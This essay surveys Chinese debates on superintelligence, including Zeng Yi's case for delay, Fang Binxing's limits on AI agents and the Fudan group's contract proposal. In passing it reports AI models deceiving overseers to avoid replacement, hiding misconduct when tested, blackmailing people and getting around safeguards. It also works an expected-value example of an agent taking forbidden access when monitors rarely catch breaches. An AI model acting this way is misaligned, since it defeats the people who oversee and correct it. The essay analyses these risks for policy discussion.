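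Di's social forecast is also hard to reconcile with his doubts. He expects AI to destroy jobs in every field from the humanities to engineering and to create few new ones, because robots will make and repair other robots. Society would split into people who control AI and people controlled by it. This would require AI to do nearly all the work people do now, which is close to AGI. So Di disagrees with Wu mainly about the step from AGI to superintelligence, and about who benefits along the way.

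He recommends that China focus on winning users rather than reaching the singularity first. He thinks the contest will depend on data and revenue from the six billion people outside China and the United States, and he wants the state to subsidise Chinese AI abroad, even at a loss. If he is right about the value of that data, the strategy would also help Chinese companies build more capable models.

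### Whether AI needs a body

Many Chinese scientists accept that AI can reach human level but doubt that software alone will get it there. Qian describes a shared view that AI needs a "brain" that handles images as well as language, a model of how the physical world responds to actions, and a robot body. The results of the robot's actions then become training data, in what Zhang Peng calls a closed loop. Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen place embodied AI, which acts through a physical body, at the final stage of the path to AGI. Andrew Yao considers it crucial for understanding the physical world but still sees large models as the foundation.

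If they are right, self-improvement will be slow, because robots have to act in real time and factories have to build them. People would then have more time to notice problems than they would in an intelligence explosion inside a data centre. Qian adds that the theory is convenient for China, which has a large manufacturing base but too few advanced chips. The theory that code matters most is equally convenient for American laboratories, which have plenty of chips.

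Progress up to December 2026 favours the software route, at least in the short term. AI systems without bodies were writing most of the code at leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. The Shanghai institute's automated search for architectures didn't need a robot either. Physical experience may be necessary for AI that can do everything people do, but an AI could become very good at AI research, and hard to control, well before it could do physical tasks such as cooking.

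### The ShanghaiTech note on bottlenecks

ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) ("From AGI to ASI"), a discussion note from July, is the most detailed Chinese treatment of what might stop superintelligence. It draws on Google DeepMind research and covers the same four routes to ASI as *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an English paper published the month before. The routes are more computing power and data, new algorithms, recursive self-improvement, and large groups of AGI systems working together.

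The note defines ASI as a system that reliably outperforms organisations of tens of thousands of top experts, working for years, in almost every field. A system could fall short of this and still be far more capable than any individual who tries to supervise it.

The note reports that computing hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 to 6 times more efficient, for combined growth of about tenfold a year. (Multiplying the figures gives between 11 and 22.) It then says that if the trend lasts until the end of the century, researchers will have tens of thousands of times today's computing power. Tenfold annual growth would reach that level in less than five years, so the note presumably means the end of the decade. The error could lead readers to think there are 70 years to prepare.

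Against this growth the note sets several bottlenecks:

- **Data.** Developers may run out of high-quality human text by the end of the decade. Training on unfiltered AI output can make models worse.
- **Energy and chips.** Larger models need more electricity and faster links between chips, and investment will dry up if AI does not earn enough to pay for them.
- **Abstraction.** Models learn from concepts that people have already formed. The note doubts that a model trained only on early science could work out calculus, gravitation and general relativity by itself.
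- **Physical testing.** Chemical reactions and biological processes take time, however fast an AI can think.
- **Harder research.** Keeping chip progress on its historical trend now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.
- **Regulation.** A disaster could lead governments to require licences or impose a pause, though military rivalry might push them to continue anyway.

AI progress in 2026 has weakened some of these objections more than others. By December, AI had solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine what people already know. These results don't settle the note's question of whether AI can form new concepts from raw observation. Mathematics is also a field where a computer can check the answers, so AI can generate its own reliable training data there, which is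 the note's proposed way around the shortage of text. In medicine or materials science, researchers still have to test answers in a laboratory, and progress in mathematics doesn't speed up those tests.

The note acknowledges that the shortage of researchers may also disappear if AI can do the research. The need for physical testing therefore looks like the technical limit most likely to last, but it restricts what a superintelligence could discover about the world more than it restricts companies' ability to build one.

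According to the note, superintelligence is still possible even if individual systems stall for a long time at or slightly above the level of top human experts, because many of them working together could form a superintelligent group. The note also lists regulation among the bottlenecks, which implies that governments could delay superintelligence, a possibility that Wu's speech does not mention.

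### Eric Xu's argument for speeding up

On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, responded to warnings from American companies. He suggested that the Americans might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not, because they had far more computing power. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace", he said, until they could feel the risks too. He also called for a balance between development and managing risk, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026).

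Some Chinese state media called the American warnings propaganda that month, but Xu did not. His premise also has independent support from Qian, who told the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their work is closer to the frontier (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. If more capable models are more dangerous, building them to learn about the dangers is itself dangerous, especially for companies that release their weights. Developers can also learn from other people's experience. OpenAI had said that same week that it would regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. Xu also has a commercial interest, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that faster development would require. However, he said the same day that Huawei already could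 not make enough to meet demand.

The claim that Chinese models were not yet advanced enough to show such risks was already doubtful. Reuters describes an American fear that autonomous systems could bypass their safeguards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around its restrictions in a British testing environment the month before. Nobody lost control of the model, but the episode was the kind of warning Xu thought Chinese developers could not yet see.

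## The call to prohibit superintelligence and its Chinese supporters, from October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when most scientists agree that developers will keep the work safe and under control, and when the public gives it "strong public buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause, the prohibition has no time limit, but it covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep developing weaker systems.

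The organisers define superintelligence in two ways. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. A system that beat every person at two thirds of such tasks would be prohibited only under the press release's wording.

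By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had reported 134,015 signatures on the call. An earlier count of 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute filters out spam and duplicates and reviews every name it publishes, but it contacts only some signatories directly. The best-known signatories come from groups that rarely agree. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

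### The Chinese signatories

At least four prominent Chinese scholars support the Statement. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named two of them in October 2025, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Zeng Yi named himself and Xue Lan as backers during a public discussion in Washington, which Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* transcribes. Their main posts are:

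- **Andrew Yao:** dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.
- **Ya-Qin Zhang:** founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.
- **Zeng Yi:** researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.
- **Xue Lan:** dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and of its Institute for AI International Governance.

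The Carnegie Endowment calls Xue an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and counts both him and Yao among the key "policy entrepreneurs" behind China's AI safety association. But the four signed as individuals, and none of them runs a company that trains frontier models. A prohibition would affect them much less than Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in 2024.

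### Zeng Yi's argument in *People's Daily*

Zeng made the fullest Chinese case for delaying the development of superintelligence in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. The paper published the interview on 9 January 2026 as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"). China Daily published English excerpts on 12 February in *Superintelligence development* (2026).

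Zeng first distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. He uses "AGI" to mean an information-processing tool that generalises well, approaches or matches human intelligence, and has many uses. Superintelligence, he says, would surpass people in every respect, and people would regard it as almost a living being. It would have its own consciousness, and many of its thoughts and actions would be hard to understand and even harder to control. He says people hope it will be "super-altruistic", but it might be "super-malevolent", and this uncertainty worries them.

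Peng objects that people have eventually learned to enjoy the benefits of each technological revolution and avoid the harms, and asks why superintelligence should be different. Zeng replies that no earlier tool could think for itself or exceed human intelligence. He adds that the damage would spread beyond any one area, such as jobs or privacy, and that a superintelligence's abilities could turn even a slight difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.

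He therefore wants safety to be the "first principle" of developing superintelligence, like a gene that nobody can delete. He thinks developers should not lower a safeguard even when the safeguard makes a model less capable. He thinks repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can handle familiar problems such as leaks of private data, but he expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, today's main method of instilling values, to fail for superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

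The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. People could not reliably understand or control a superintelligence.
2. Nobody can know in advance whether its aims would match human ones, and current training probably cannot make them match.
3. Because it would be so capable, even a small mismatch could cause irreversible catastrophe.
4. People should not build something that might cause irreversible catastrophe until they have good evidence that it won't.

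It follows that developers should hold off until such evidence exists.

Peng's question about history challenges the fourth premise. People made earlier technologies safer largely by learning from accidents, which is possible only if the accidents are survivable. Under Zeng's third premise, accidents with superintelligence would not be. If he is right, the history of earlier technologies is little reassurance. Waiting also has a drawback, since a superintelligence might find cures for people who will otherwise die. The organisers answer that controllable AI tools built for particular problems in health or energy can provide many of the benefits. That seems right for some of the benefits, but nobody knows how many.

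The second premise needs more support than the mere possibility that a superintelligence would be malevolent. Zeng's reason to expect trouble is that the internet records a great deal of bad human behaviour and AI will learn from it. In Washington he said that his institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each. The same data also records human kindness, so his argument shows that nobody can assume a superintelligence will have good aims, but not that bad aims are likely.

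### Does the argument need consciousness?

Zeng says that a superintelligence *would* be conscious, and gives no evidence for it in the interview. The organisers' definitions mention only performance.

His own evidence suggests that the warning doesn't depend on AI being conscious. He cites research in which current language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they recognised they were being tested. Yet according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he regards current AI as a tool without real understanding. If such a tool can deceive its overseers, a far more capable one could too, so the first premise doesn't require AI to have an inner life.

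The examples also make his distinction between AGI and superintelligence less clear. If systems weaker than AGI already resist replacement, AGI may not be the manageable tool he describes, and a prohibition that starts only at superintelligence might come too late.

Consciousness matters more to Zeng's remedy than to his warning. He doubts that rules imposed from outside will hold, and hopes that a superintelligence will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. Empathy in the full sense seems to require feeling something. If a superintelligence is not conscious, his warning still applies, but this remedy may be unavailable, and developers would need another way to make the system give weight to human interests.

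### What publication in a Party newspaper shows

The Chinese interview is milder than the document it discusses. Peng describes the Statement as a call to *zanhuan* (暂缓), which means to postpone or hold off, although the English word is "prohibition". China Daily puts "prohibition" in quotation marks and adds "temporary". Zeng doesn't ask for a ban in the printed interview, and he closes by advising that it would be better to slow down "slightly" (稍稍) and lay firm foundations for safety. In Washington three months later, he described the signatories as saying that "we should stop superintelligence". The interview's softer wording came from either Zeng or the newspaper's editors.

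By January 2026, six months before Xi spoke about loss of control, the Party's main newspaper was willing to publish a warning that superintelligence could bring catastrophe and to let a signatory explain why so many scientists were worried. Zeng was probably expressing his own view, since he had given the UN Security Council a similar warning in 2023.

The China Daily article doesn't show that the Party supports a prohibition. It is an interview on page 7, and the newspaper attached a notice that the views were not necessarily its own. The interview also fits existing policy. Peng says that some developed countries have the accelerator "pressed to the floor", and Zeng recommends China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world, so a reader could agree with all of it and conclude that the Americans should slow down.

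### Yao on deception and proof

In June 2025, four months before the Statement, the South China Morning Post reported Yao as saying that AI was beginning to "cross boundaries" and could pose an "existential risk" if it got out of control. His prediction that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people matters for the Statement's first condition, because a scientific consensus on safety would have to rest largely on tests, and a deceptive model could mislead the testers.

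A month later, he raised a different problem in an interview for *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025). He said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design and that AGI was arriving faster than expected. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will put any list in the right order, but nobody can prove that a large neural network will never deceive its users, partly because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of deception.

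Zeng went further in Washington and suggested that AI with mathematically provable, 100% safety may be impossible. He cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s ended the hope of a complete mathematics in which a mechanical procedure could settle every question. That inference is too quick, because Turing's result only rules out a single procedure that correctly predicts the behaviour of every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program if they design it to make such proofs possible. Yao's point is the more serious obstacle, because developers don't design neural networks that way.

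If Zeng is right, though, the first condition can't require certainty, or the prohibition would be permanent. He doesn't want a permanent prohibition. He told the panel that he was not against powerful AI, and he hopes for a "symbiotic society" of people, animals and a super-altruistic AI. So scientists would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and the Statement gives no figure. Different people might consider a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction "safe".

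### The panel with Senator Sanders

Zeng and Xue spoke by video link on 29 April 2026 at a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in the US Capitol. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) called the event a rare cross-border discussion.

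Asked whether people exaggerate the risk of extinction, Zeng said that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical method for doing so. He said AI could escape control if people handed over decisions to it, or if they failed to notice when they needed to step in, because it worked too fast or its behaviour was too hard to interpret.

Xue focused more on institutions. According to the transcript in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he said international efforts are fragmented because the risks are uncertain, technology changes faster than governance, and rivalry keeps the major AI countries apart. He rejected the idea of a US-China race and proposed joint work on safety standards and emergency protocols.

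Xue's account of Chinese regulation is hard to reconcile with a prohibition. He described acting quickly, accepting that rules will have gaps, and fixing them later. He also said that regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work. This approach depends on mistakes being correctable, and Zeng denies that they would be with superintelligence. Xue made an exception for "clear danger to public interests", which a signatory could interpret as covering superintelligence. But he didn't say that it does, and he didn't call for a ban in his answers to Sanders.

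The American reaction was largely about who had been invited. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* pointed to the two men's roles on a committee backed by China's science ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same.

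In June WIRED reported on fears shared by Chinese and American experts. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), the experts warned that competition without cooperation created cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both countries. Other outlets repeated the report's line that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment", but the speaker was a scientist at MIT. The report is evidence of support for cooperation against cyberattacks, a much more modest goal than prohibiting superintelligence.

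### Objections to a prohibition

Governments can ban something before it exists, as many did when they outlawed human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. Some critics of prohibiting superintelligence disagree, and Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". The difficulty is defining where superintelligence begins, since developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. A workable ban would have to stop them at some earlier point that inspectors can measure, and would therefore also stop some harmless projects.

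DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that the conditions for lifting the prohibition may be impossible to meet, because nobody can demonstrate control over something smarter than themselves. The signatories could accept this, because if nobody can ever show that a superintelligence is safe, that is a reason not to build one. Stuart Russell, who signed, denies that the Statement is a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" and calls it a demand for adequate safety measures, but that description fits only if someone could eventually meet the demand.

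**Verification.** A country that stopped developing superintelligence would want to know that others had stopped too. Large training runs need data centres full of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably find the biggest projects. Finding them will get harder as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, which is the low end of the range in the ShanghaiTech note, a developer two years from now will need a ninth of the computing power to get the same result. Any limit on computing power would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch more and more sites.

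Zeng proposes an international institution with the power to carry out its decisions, but none exists yet. Imperfect inspection could still delay superintelligence if only the largest projects can build it, but a government that expects its rival to cheat may not accept that risk.

Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. According to an essay published by Tsinghua CISS, defining AI risk has itself become a contest between countries, and the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" is partly a strategic choice.

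The complaint is stronger against an immediate pause, or against chip controls, than against this Statement. An immediate pause would stop everyone at once and preserve the gap, whereas a ceiling at superintelligence would stop the leader first and let others catch up. The Americans would still have more computing power, and so an advantage if the agreement collapsed. Zeng puts the heavier duty on countries with the most advanced technology, which here means the United States above all. Bessent's complaint is almost the reverse of Beijing's, and they can't both be right about who would gain.

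The objection that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms is older than the Statement. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) made it in the year of the pause letter. According to Fudan University, the Renmin University philosopher Liu Yongmou calls superintelligence research a "dangerous fantasy" and dismisses AGI as a marketing ploy. Liu also wants AI to grow only within limits and to serve controllable, human-centred uses, which is close to what the Statement's organisers want. A person can therefore think the talk of superintelligence is hype and still favour not trying to build it.

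The Chinese signatories have also warned of nearer dangers. Zeng told Sanders that people who misunderstand today's AI could cause a catastrophe without any superintelligence. Yao and Zhang took part in the London dialogue of April 2026. Its statement warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The critics are right that a prohibition on superintelligence would do nothing about deepfakes or lost jobs, and governments would need other rules for those.

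Asia Times observes that most of the public intellectuals behind the call are Western and contrasts their concerns with Chinese discussion. A KPMG survey of 47 countries, cited in the New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, gives some support to the contrast. In it, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. *Mandate of AI*, an account of visits to nearly every major Chinese laboratory in spring 2026, describes researchers who were absorbed in the technology and did not seem to think of themselves as responsible for humanity's fate.

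But the KPMG question was about AI in general, and someone who likes driverless taxis and medical chatbots can still oppose superintelligence. The organisers' own American survey also needs careful reading. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts people who were undecided or wanted milder regulation as opponents of the race.

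Opinion in China is a bigger problem for the second condition. Most respondents to Zeng's 2021 survey favoured developing strong AI, including superintelligence. If the wider Chinese public agrees, "strong public buy-in" may already exist there, though not in the United States, and the prohibition in China might then depend entirely on the scientists. The Statement doesn't say whose public has to agree.

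## Chinese scholars' proposals for ethical limits, 2025–2026

Zeng Yi and the other Chinese signatories of the 2025 Statement want developers not to build superintelligence until it is safe. Other Chinese scholars have proposed limits that could apply while development continues. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist, would forbid AI systems to make certain decisions by themselves. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a government centre, would not allow an AGI into society unless people can observe and constrain it. A group led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng at Fudan University in Shanghai wants people and machines to enter a kind of contract. All of these proposals need someone who can notice a breach and enforce the limit, even if the system is more capable than its overseers.

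### Four decisions an AI may not make

Fang, a professor at Guangzhou University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, set out four prohibitions in a talk on 20 November 2026. He paired each with a permission, according to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* ("How Do We Set Boundaries for AI Agents?", 2026):

- An AI may make its own plans, but may not rewrite its final goals.
- It may improve itself, but may not approve its own evolution.
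- It may use resources, but may not build a self-driven cycle of expansion.
- It may use tools, but may not widen its own permissions.

Fang calls the danger "derived" safety risk (衍生安全). An agent working by itself does something that people neither expected nor authorised, even if the technology has no flaw and nobody is attacking it. His examples include experiments in which AI agents blackmailed people. He says there is no evidence that AI has self-awareness or feelings, but that an agent can be dangerous without them. In his view, an agent that can plan and gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle.

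Suppose, for example, that an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task that requires access to a file. Its supervisor refuses half of all requests for access, so asking is worth 5 points on average. If the penalty for taking the file without permission is 20 points but monitors catch only one breach in ten, the average penalty is 2 points, and taking the file is worth 8. The penalty would have to exceed 50 points to make asking the better choice. A more capable agent would probably be harder to catch, so the same penalty would deter it less.

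Fang traces the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. He contrasts it with training that uses a loss function, which measures how far a model's output is from a target. In his view, a loss function keeps a model to "procedural justice" (过程正义), while a reward function makes it pursue the best result and weakens its constraints. For example, a model trained to copy an expert's chess moves will play roughly as the expert does, but a model rewarded only for winning may learn to cheat.

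The contrast is useful but overstated. A developer can turn a reward into a loss by changing its sign, so the important difference is whether training scores the steps or only the result. Developers can reward good steps too. Copying doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because a model that learns from human writing can learn to deceive.

Fang's rules are looser than the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists set in Beijing in 2024. The Beijing red lines required human help as well as approval for an AI to improve itself, and they forbade deception, which Fang's list omits. Both sets of rules would allow superintelligence if people approved each step towards it.

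The rule on permissions is the easiest of the four to enforce, because a company can store an agent's access rights on a separate system and record every attempt to change them. An agent may still get around its restrictions, as Kimi K3 did. Cloud providers could help enforce the rule on resources by watching for an agent that earns money, rents more computing power and uses it to earn more. But a successful business does much the same, so someone would have to decide when the expansion had stopped serving the user.

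The ban on self-approval has the same weakness as the Beijing rule on self-improvement. A manager's signature adds very little oversight if the AI designed its successor, chose the tests and summarised the results.

The ban on rewriting final goals is the hardest to check, because a neural network contains no readable list of its goals and observers have to infer them from its behaviour. The ban also does not cover the main case in the basic argument for worry, where training gives a system the wrong goals from the start. Such a system could obey the ban, since it would have reason to keep its goals as they are.

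The rules on resources and permissions partly fill this gap. Systems with very different goals may all seek resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University listed it among four ways alignment can fail, in a talk summarised in Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025). If Yan is right, monitors could notice a system acquiring resources even if they didn't know its ultimate goal.

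### Safety as part of the structure

Fan Yaolin works at a cyberspace security research centre under the industry ministry. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of AGI Do We Need?"), published in *Guangming Daily* on 5 November 2026, Fan writes that people who celebrate benchmark scores and people who call for a pause both make the mistake of arguing about how much capability to allow. Fan would first ask whether people can observe what an AGI does, trace its effects to their causes, and constrain it. Fan calls this "governable generality" (可治理的通用性).

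Tracing matters more once AI acts as well as talks. An agent's wrong instruction can pass from one company's system to the next, and the error can grow until nobody can tell which step caused the damage. Fan therefore wants regulators to follow a whole course of action, not only check each output. The essay's precedent is a guide to online advertising that follows the path from seeing an advertisement to buying the product. An advertising platform can trace that path because it records every click, but no single body would hold all the records of an AGI that worked across many companies.

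Fan rejects building AGI first and controlling it afterwards with rules and adversarial testing. A model may fake good behaviour when it has information about its training or monitoring. A model that learns to exploit a flaw in its reward may go on to exploit its oversight too. Defenders also have to block every route around a safeguard, while an attacker needs only one. Fan concludes that safety should be part of an AI's design, like the load-bearing structure of a building.

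This is a good argument against trusting external guardrails alone, but nobody yet knows how to build the alternative, a large model whose structure guarantees that people can constrain it. Inspectors would also have to check the guarantee, and if they did so by testing the model's behaviour, they would face the deception that Fan describes. Research into how models work internally might give them a better method.

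Fan also argues that steam engines, electricity and the internet transformed society only after people had put them into manageable and accountable systems. But the history is closer to the approach Fan rejects, because people built steam engines first and much of the regulation followed boiler explosions.

Fan's test is stricter than Fang's rules in one way, because a system could fail it before doing any harm if its developer cannot show that people can govern it, whereas a system breaks Fang's rules only by doing something. The CAC could apply such a test when a company files a model for release. However, Fan's standard is whether a system is "controllable after deployment" (部署后可控), so it would not stop a laboratory from running an ungovernable system internally.

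Fan also wants AGI designers to treat people's "cognitive autonomy" (认知自主性) as inviolable, a limit that even an obedient AGI could break. An AI that can model any person's thinking and adjust its persuasion in real time could weaken a society's ability to judge what is true. But a good tutor also models how a student thinks and tries to change it, so a usable rule would have to separate teaching from manipulation, which Fan does not do. The rule would also have to specify whether it binds governments, and Fan does not address this.

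Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, also calls for traceability. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng uses the Chernobyl disaster as a metaphor and proposes transparency rules so that investigators can assign responsibility after an accident. Weng writes about AI in general and also proposes safety thresholds, worst-case plans and backup systems.

### Is superintelligence media hype?

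Yang Qingfeng's group thinks scholars have not taken superintelligence seriously enough. In April 2025 it released *ASI: Minority Report*, named for the group's belief that only a minority accept superintelligence as a real issue. The report's list of dangers includes a system that copies itself to avoid being shut down. The report proposed virtue ethics and a new "contractual ethics" as ethical remedies, but the group later admitted that it had only outlined them.

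Liu Yongmou of Renmin University co-published the Minority Report and, at the forum where Yang presented it, called superintelligence research a fantasy. He said that relying on AGI to solve existing problems was "like extinguishing fire with gunpowder", because AGI is itself an unsolved problem. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of AGI"), he argues that engineers have no agreed definition or measure of AGI and that promoters exaggerate it. He accepts that the promotion has helped the industry grow, but wants policymakers to examine promoters' claims carefully.

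In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, Yang (2026) answers scholars who treat superintelligence as a trend in the media or a form of entertainment. He calls it "a tangible reality", not just imaginary or a product of anxiety. He accepts that the industry builds its stories through the media, but thinks critics who concentrate on this miss how superintelligence could change human existence.

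The reply explains why superintelligence would matter if it came, but not why anyone should expect it. A company can exaggerate a real technology, so Liu could be right about the marketing and Yang about the subject's importance. The lack of a definition makes laws harder to write, but it doesn't make the technology impossible. "Tangible reality" was too strong in April 2025, when no AI far exceeded people in nearly every intellectual task. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are better evidence for Yang's side than his argument about human existence, though mathematics is only one field.

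The two scholars continued to work together. Yang's institute published the group's 2026 report with Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). Liu is one of the report's nine expert advisers, according to CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026).

### Three premises that Yang's group rejects

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues argue in the 2026 report that existing work on AI risk depends on three mistaken premises. One is continuity, the idea that AI develops smoothly from narrow systems through AGI to superintelligence. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), an article in a leading Chinese social science journal, Yang compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked without fully splitting. He describes a technical break when tools become agents, a philosophical break when superintelligent agents come to know things in their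 own right, and an "ontological" break when AI changes how people exist.

If Yang is right about the breaks, tests of today's systems may reveal little about a superintelligence. But continuous progress can also bring surprises, because a gradual increase in ability can have a sudden effect, as when an AI becomes just good enough to do AI research without help.

The second premise is that regulators can sort AI into levels. Google DeepMind, for example, grades AI from "no AI" to "superhuman", and the European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. Yang's group points out that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready on time, so the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to link the start of those rules to the availability of standards. The delay shows that such standards are hard to write, but not that levels are the wrong approach. The group's own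 plan also needs thresholds and measurements.

The third premise is that AI is an instrument. People who accept it worry about misuse and malfunction, whereas the Fudan group expects superintelligence to be a new agent. The distinction is clearer in the report's Chinese version than in the English one. The Chinese version links narrow AI and AGI to "empirical" risks, such as misinformation, misuse and deception by AI, and superintelligence to "ontological" risks, which are changes in how people live and exist. The idea of ontological risk is close to Zhao Tingyang's idea of an ontological event, which the group cites.

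The Chinese version also describes superintelligence as having first-person experience and self-awareness, while the English version says only that people may understand it this way. By the Chinese description, a system could outperform every human expert and still not count as superintelligence if it weren't conscious. Fang's account is safer for setting limits because it doesn't depend on consciousness.

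Yang's group describes the new kind of risk using an idea from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people always live inside shared spaces, or "spheres". A "bubble" is an intimate space, such as that of a mother and child. A "globe" is a large community, such as a nation. "Foam" is modern society, where people are connected but isolated. The group calls a risk "spherical" when it grows inside such a relationship instead of coming from outside it.

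Its main example is a 36-year-old American man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father sued Google. In the group's view, the man and the chatbot had formed a distorted bubble, in which he had emotional needs and it had no consciousness and could bear no responsibility.

The idea covers a risk that a checklist of faults could miss, since each message in such a conversation might look harmless. But the example involves a current chatbot, so it cannot show that this kind of risk is specific to superintelligence. The group also claims that technical adjustments alone cannot reduce such risks. This is doubtful, because a chatbot that stops playing a romantic role and directs a person in crisis to human help might save lives.

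Another part of the report sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation, because the group's stated aim is to make China strong in science and technology. A table lists "value alignment" with privacy among the problems that engineers can solve and that are unlikely to cause a social crisis. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, because people would have much less need for a contract with a superintelligence if engineers could reliably give it the right values.

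### Why a contract?

The group doubts that existing approaches will be enough. *Reassurance and Empowerment*, a companion volume that develops an idea from Tencent's research institute, observes that three years of calls for stricter regulation had no clear effect and that competition between models became fiercer. Yang and his colleagues add that international treaties take years to negotiate and that the technology changes in the meantime.

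Some Chinese scholars compare a superintelligence controlled by multinational companies to the powerful ruler described by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people gave up some of their natural freedom to such a ruler to escape a war of all against all. They also warn of a Faustian bargain in which people exchange their independent judgement for productivity. They call an agreement made only from necessity a "negative" contract, which a party may leave once it becomes strong enough. They want a "positive" contract, in which people use intelligent technology to pursue a good life.

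The proposal draws on the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon's idea that morality rests on what people owe one another. Under its contract, the public could blame an AI system for causing harm, as well as the system's owners, developers and operators. This is the most practical part of the proposal, because a court can fine a company or order it to explain a decision whatever the philosophical status of its machine.

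### How the contract would handle one conflict

The report's appendix explains what an AI should do when its rules contradict each other. In its example, one rule requires the AI to enter a home to save a person, and another, meant to protect privacy, strictly forbids it to enter.

In ordinary logic, a contradiction lets a system prove anything. Let P be the statement "the robot may enter". The rescue rule makes P true, and the privacy rule makes "not P" true. Since P is true, "P or Q" is also true for any statement Q, such as "the robot may cut off the city's electricity". But "not P" rules out P, so Q must be true, and the robot has proved that it may cut off the electricity.

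Four-valued logic adds "both" and "neither" to the usual "true" and "false". The robot gives P the value "both". "P or Q" still counts as true, but "not P" no longer rules out P, so Q doesn't follow. The contradiction remains, but it can't spread to the robot's other decisions.

The conflict then reaches people through five stages:

1. **Monitoring.** The robot notices someone lying motionless inside a home.
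2. **Friction.** It compares its own predictions with those of a reference model. If the difference is above a threshold, a second module starts.
3. **Isolation.** That module tries to show that the two rules amount to the same thing at a more abstract level. When it fails, it marks the conflict "both" and suspends the decision. A small language model writes a plain explanation.
4. **Deliberation.** A standing committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public reads the explanation and makes a ruling.
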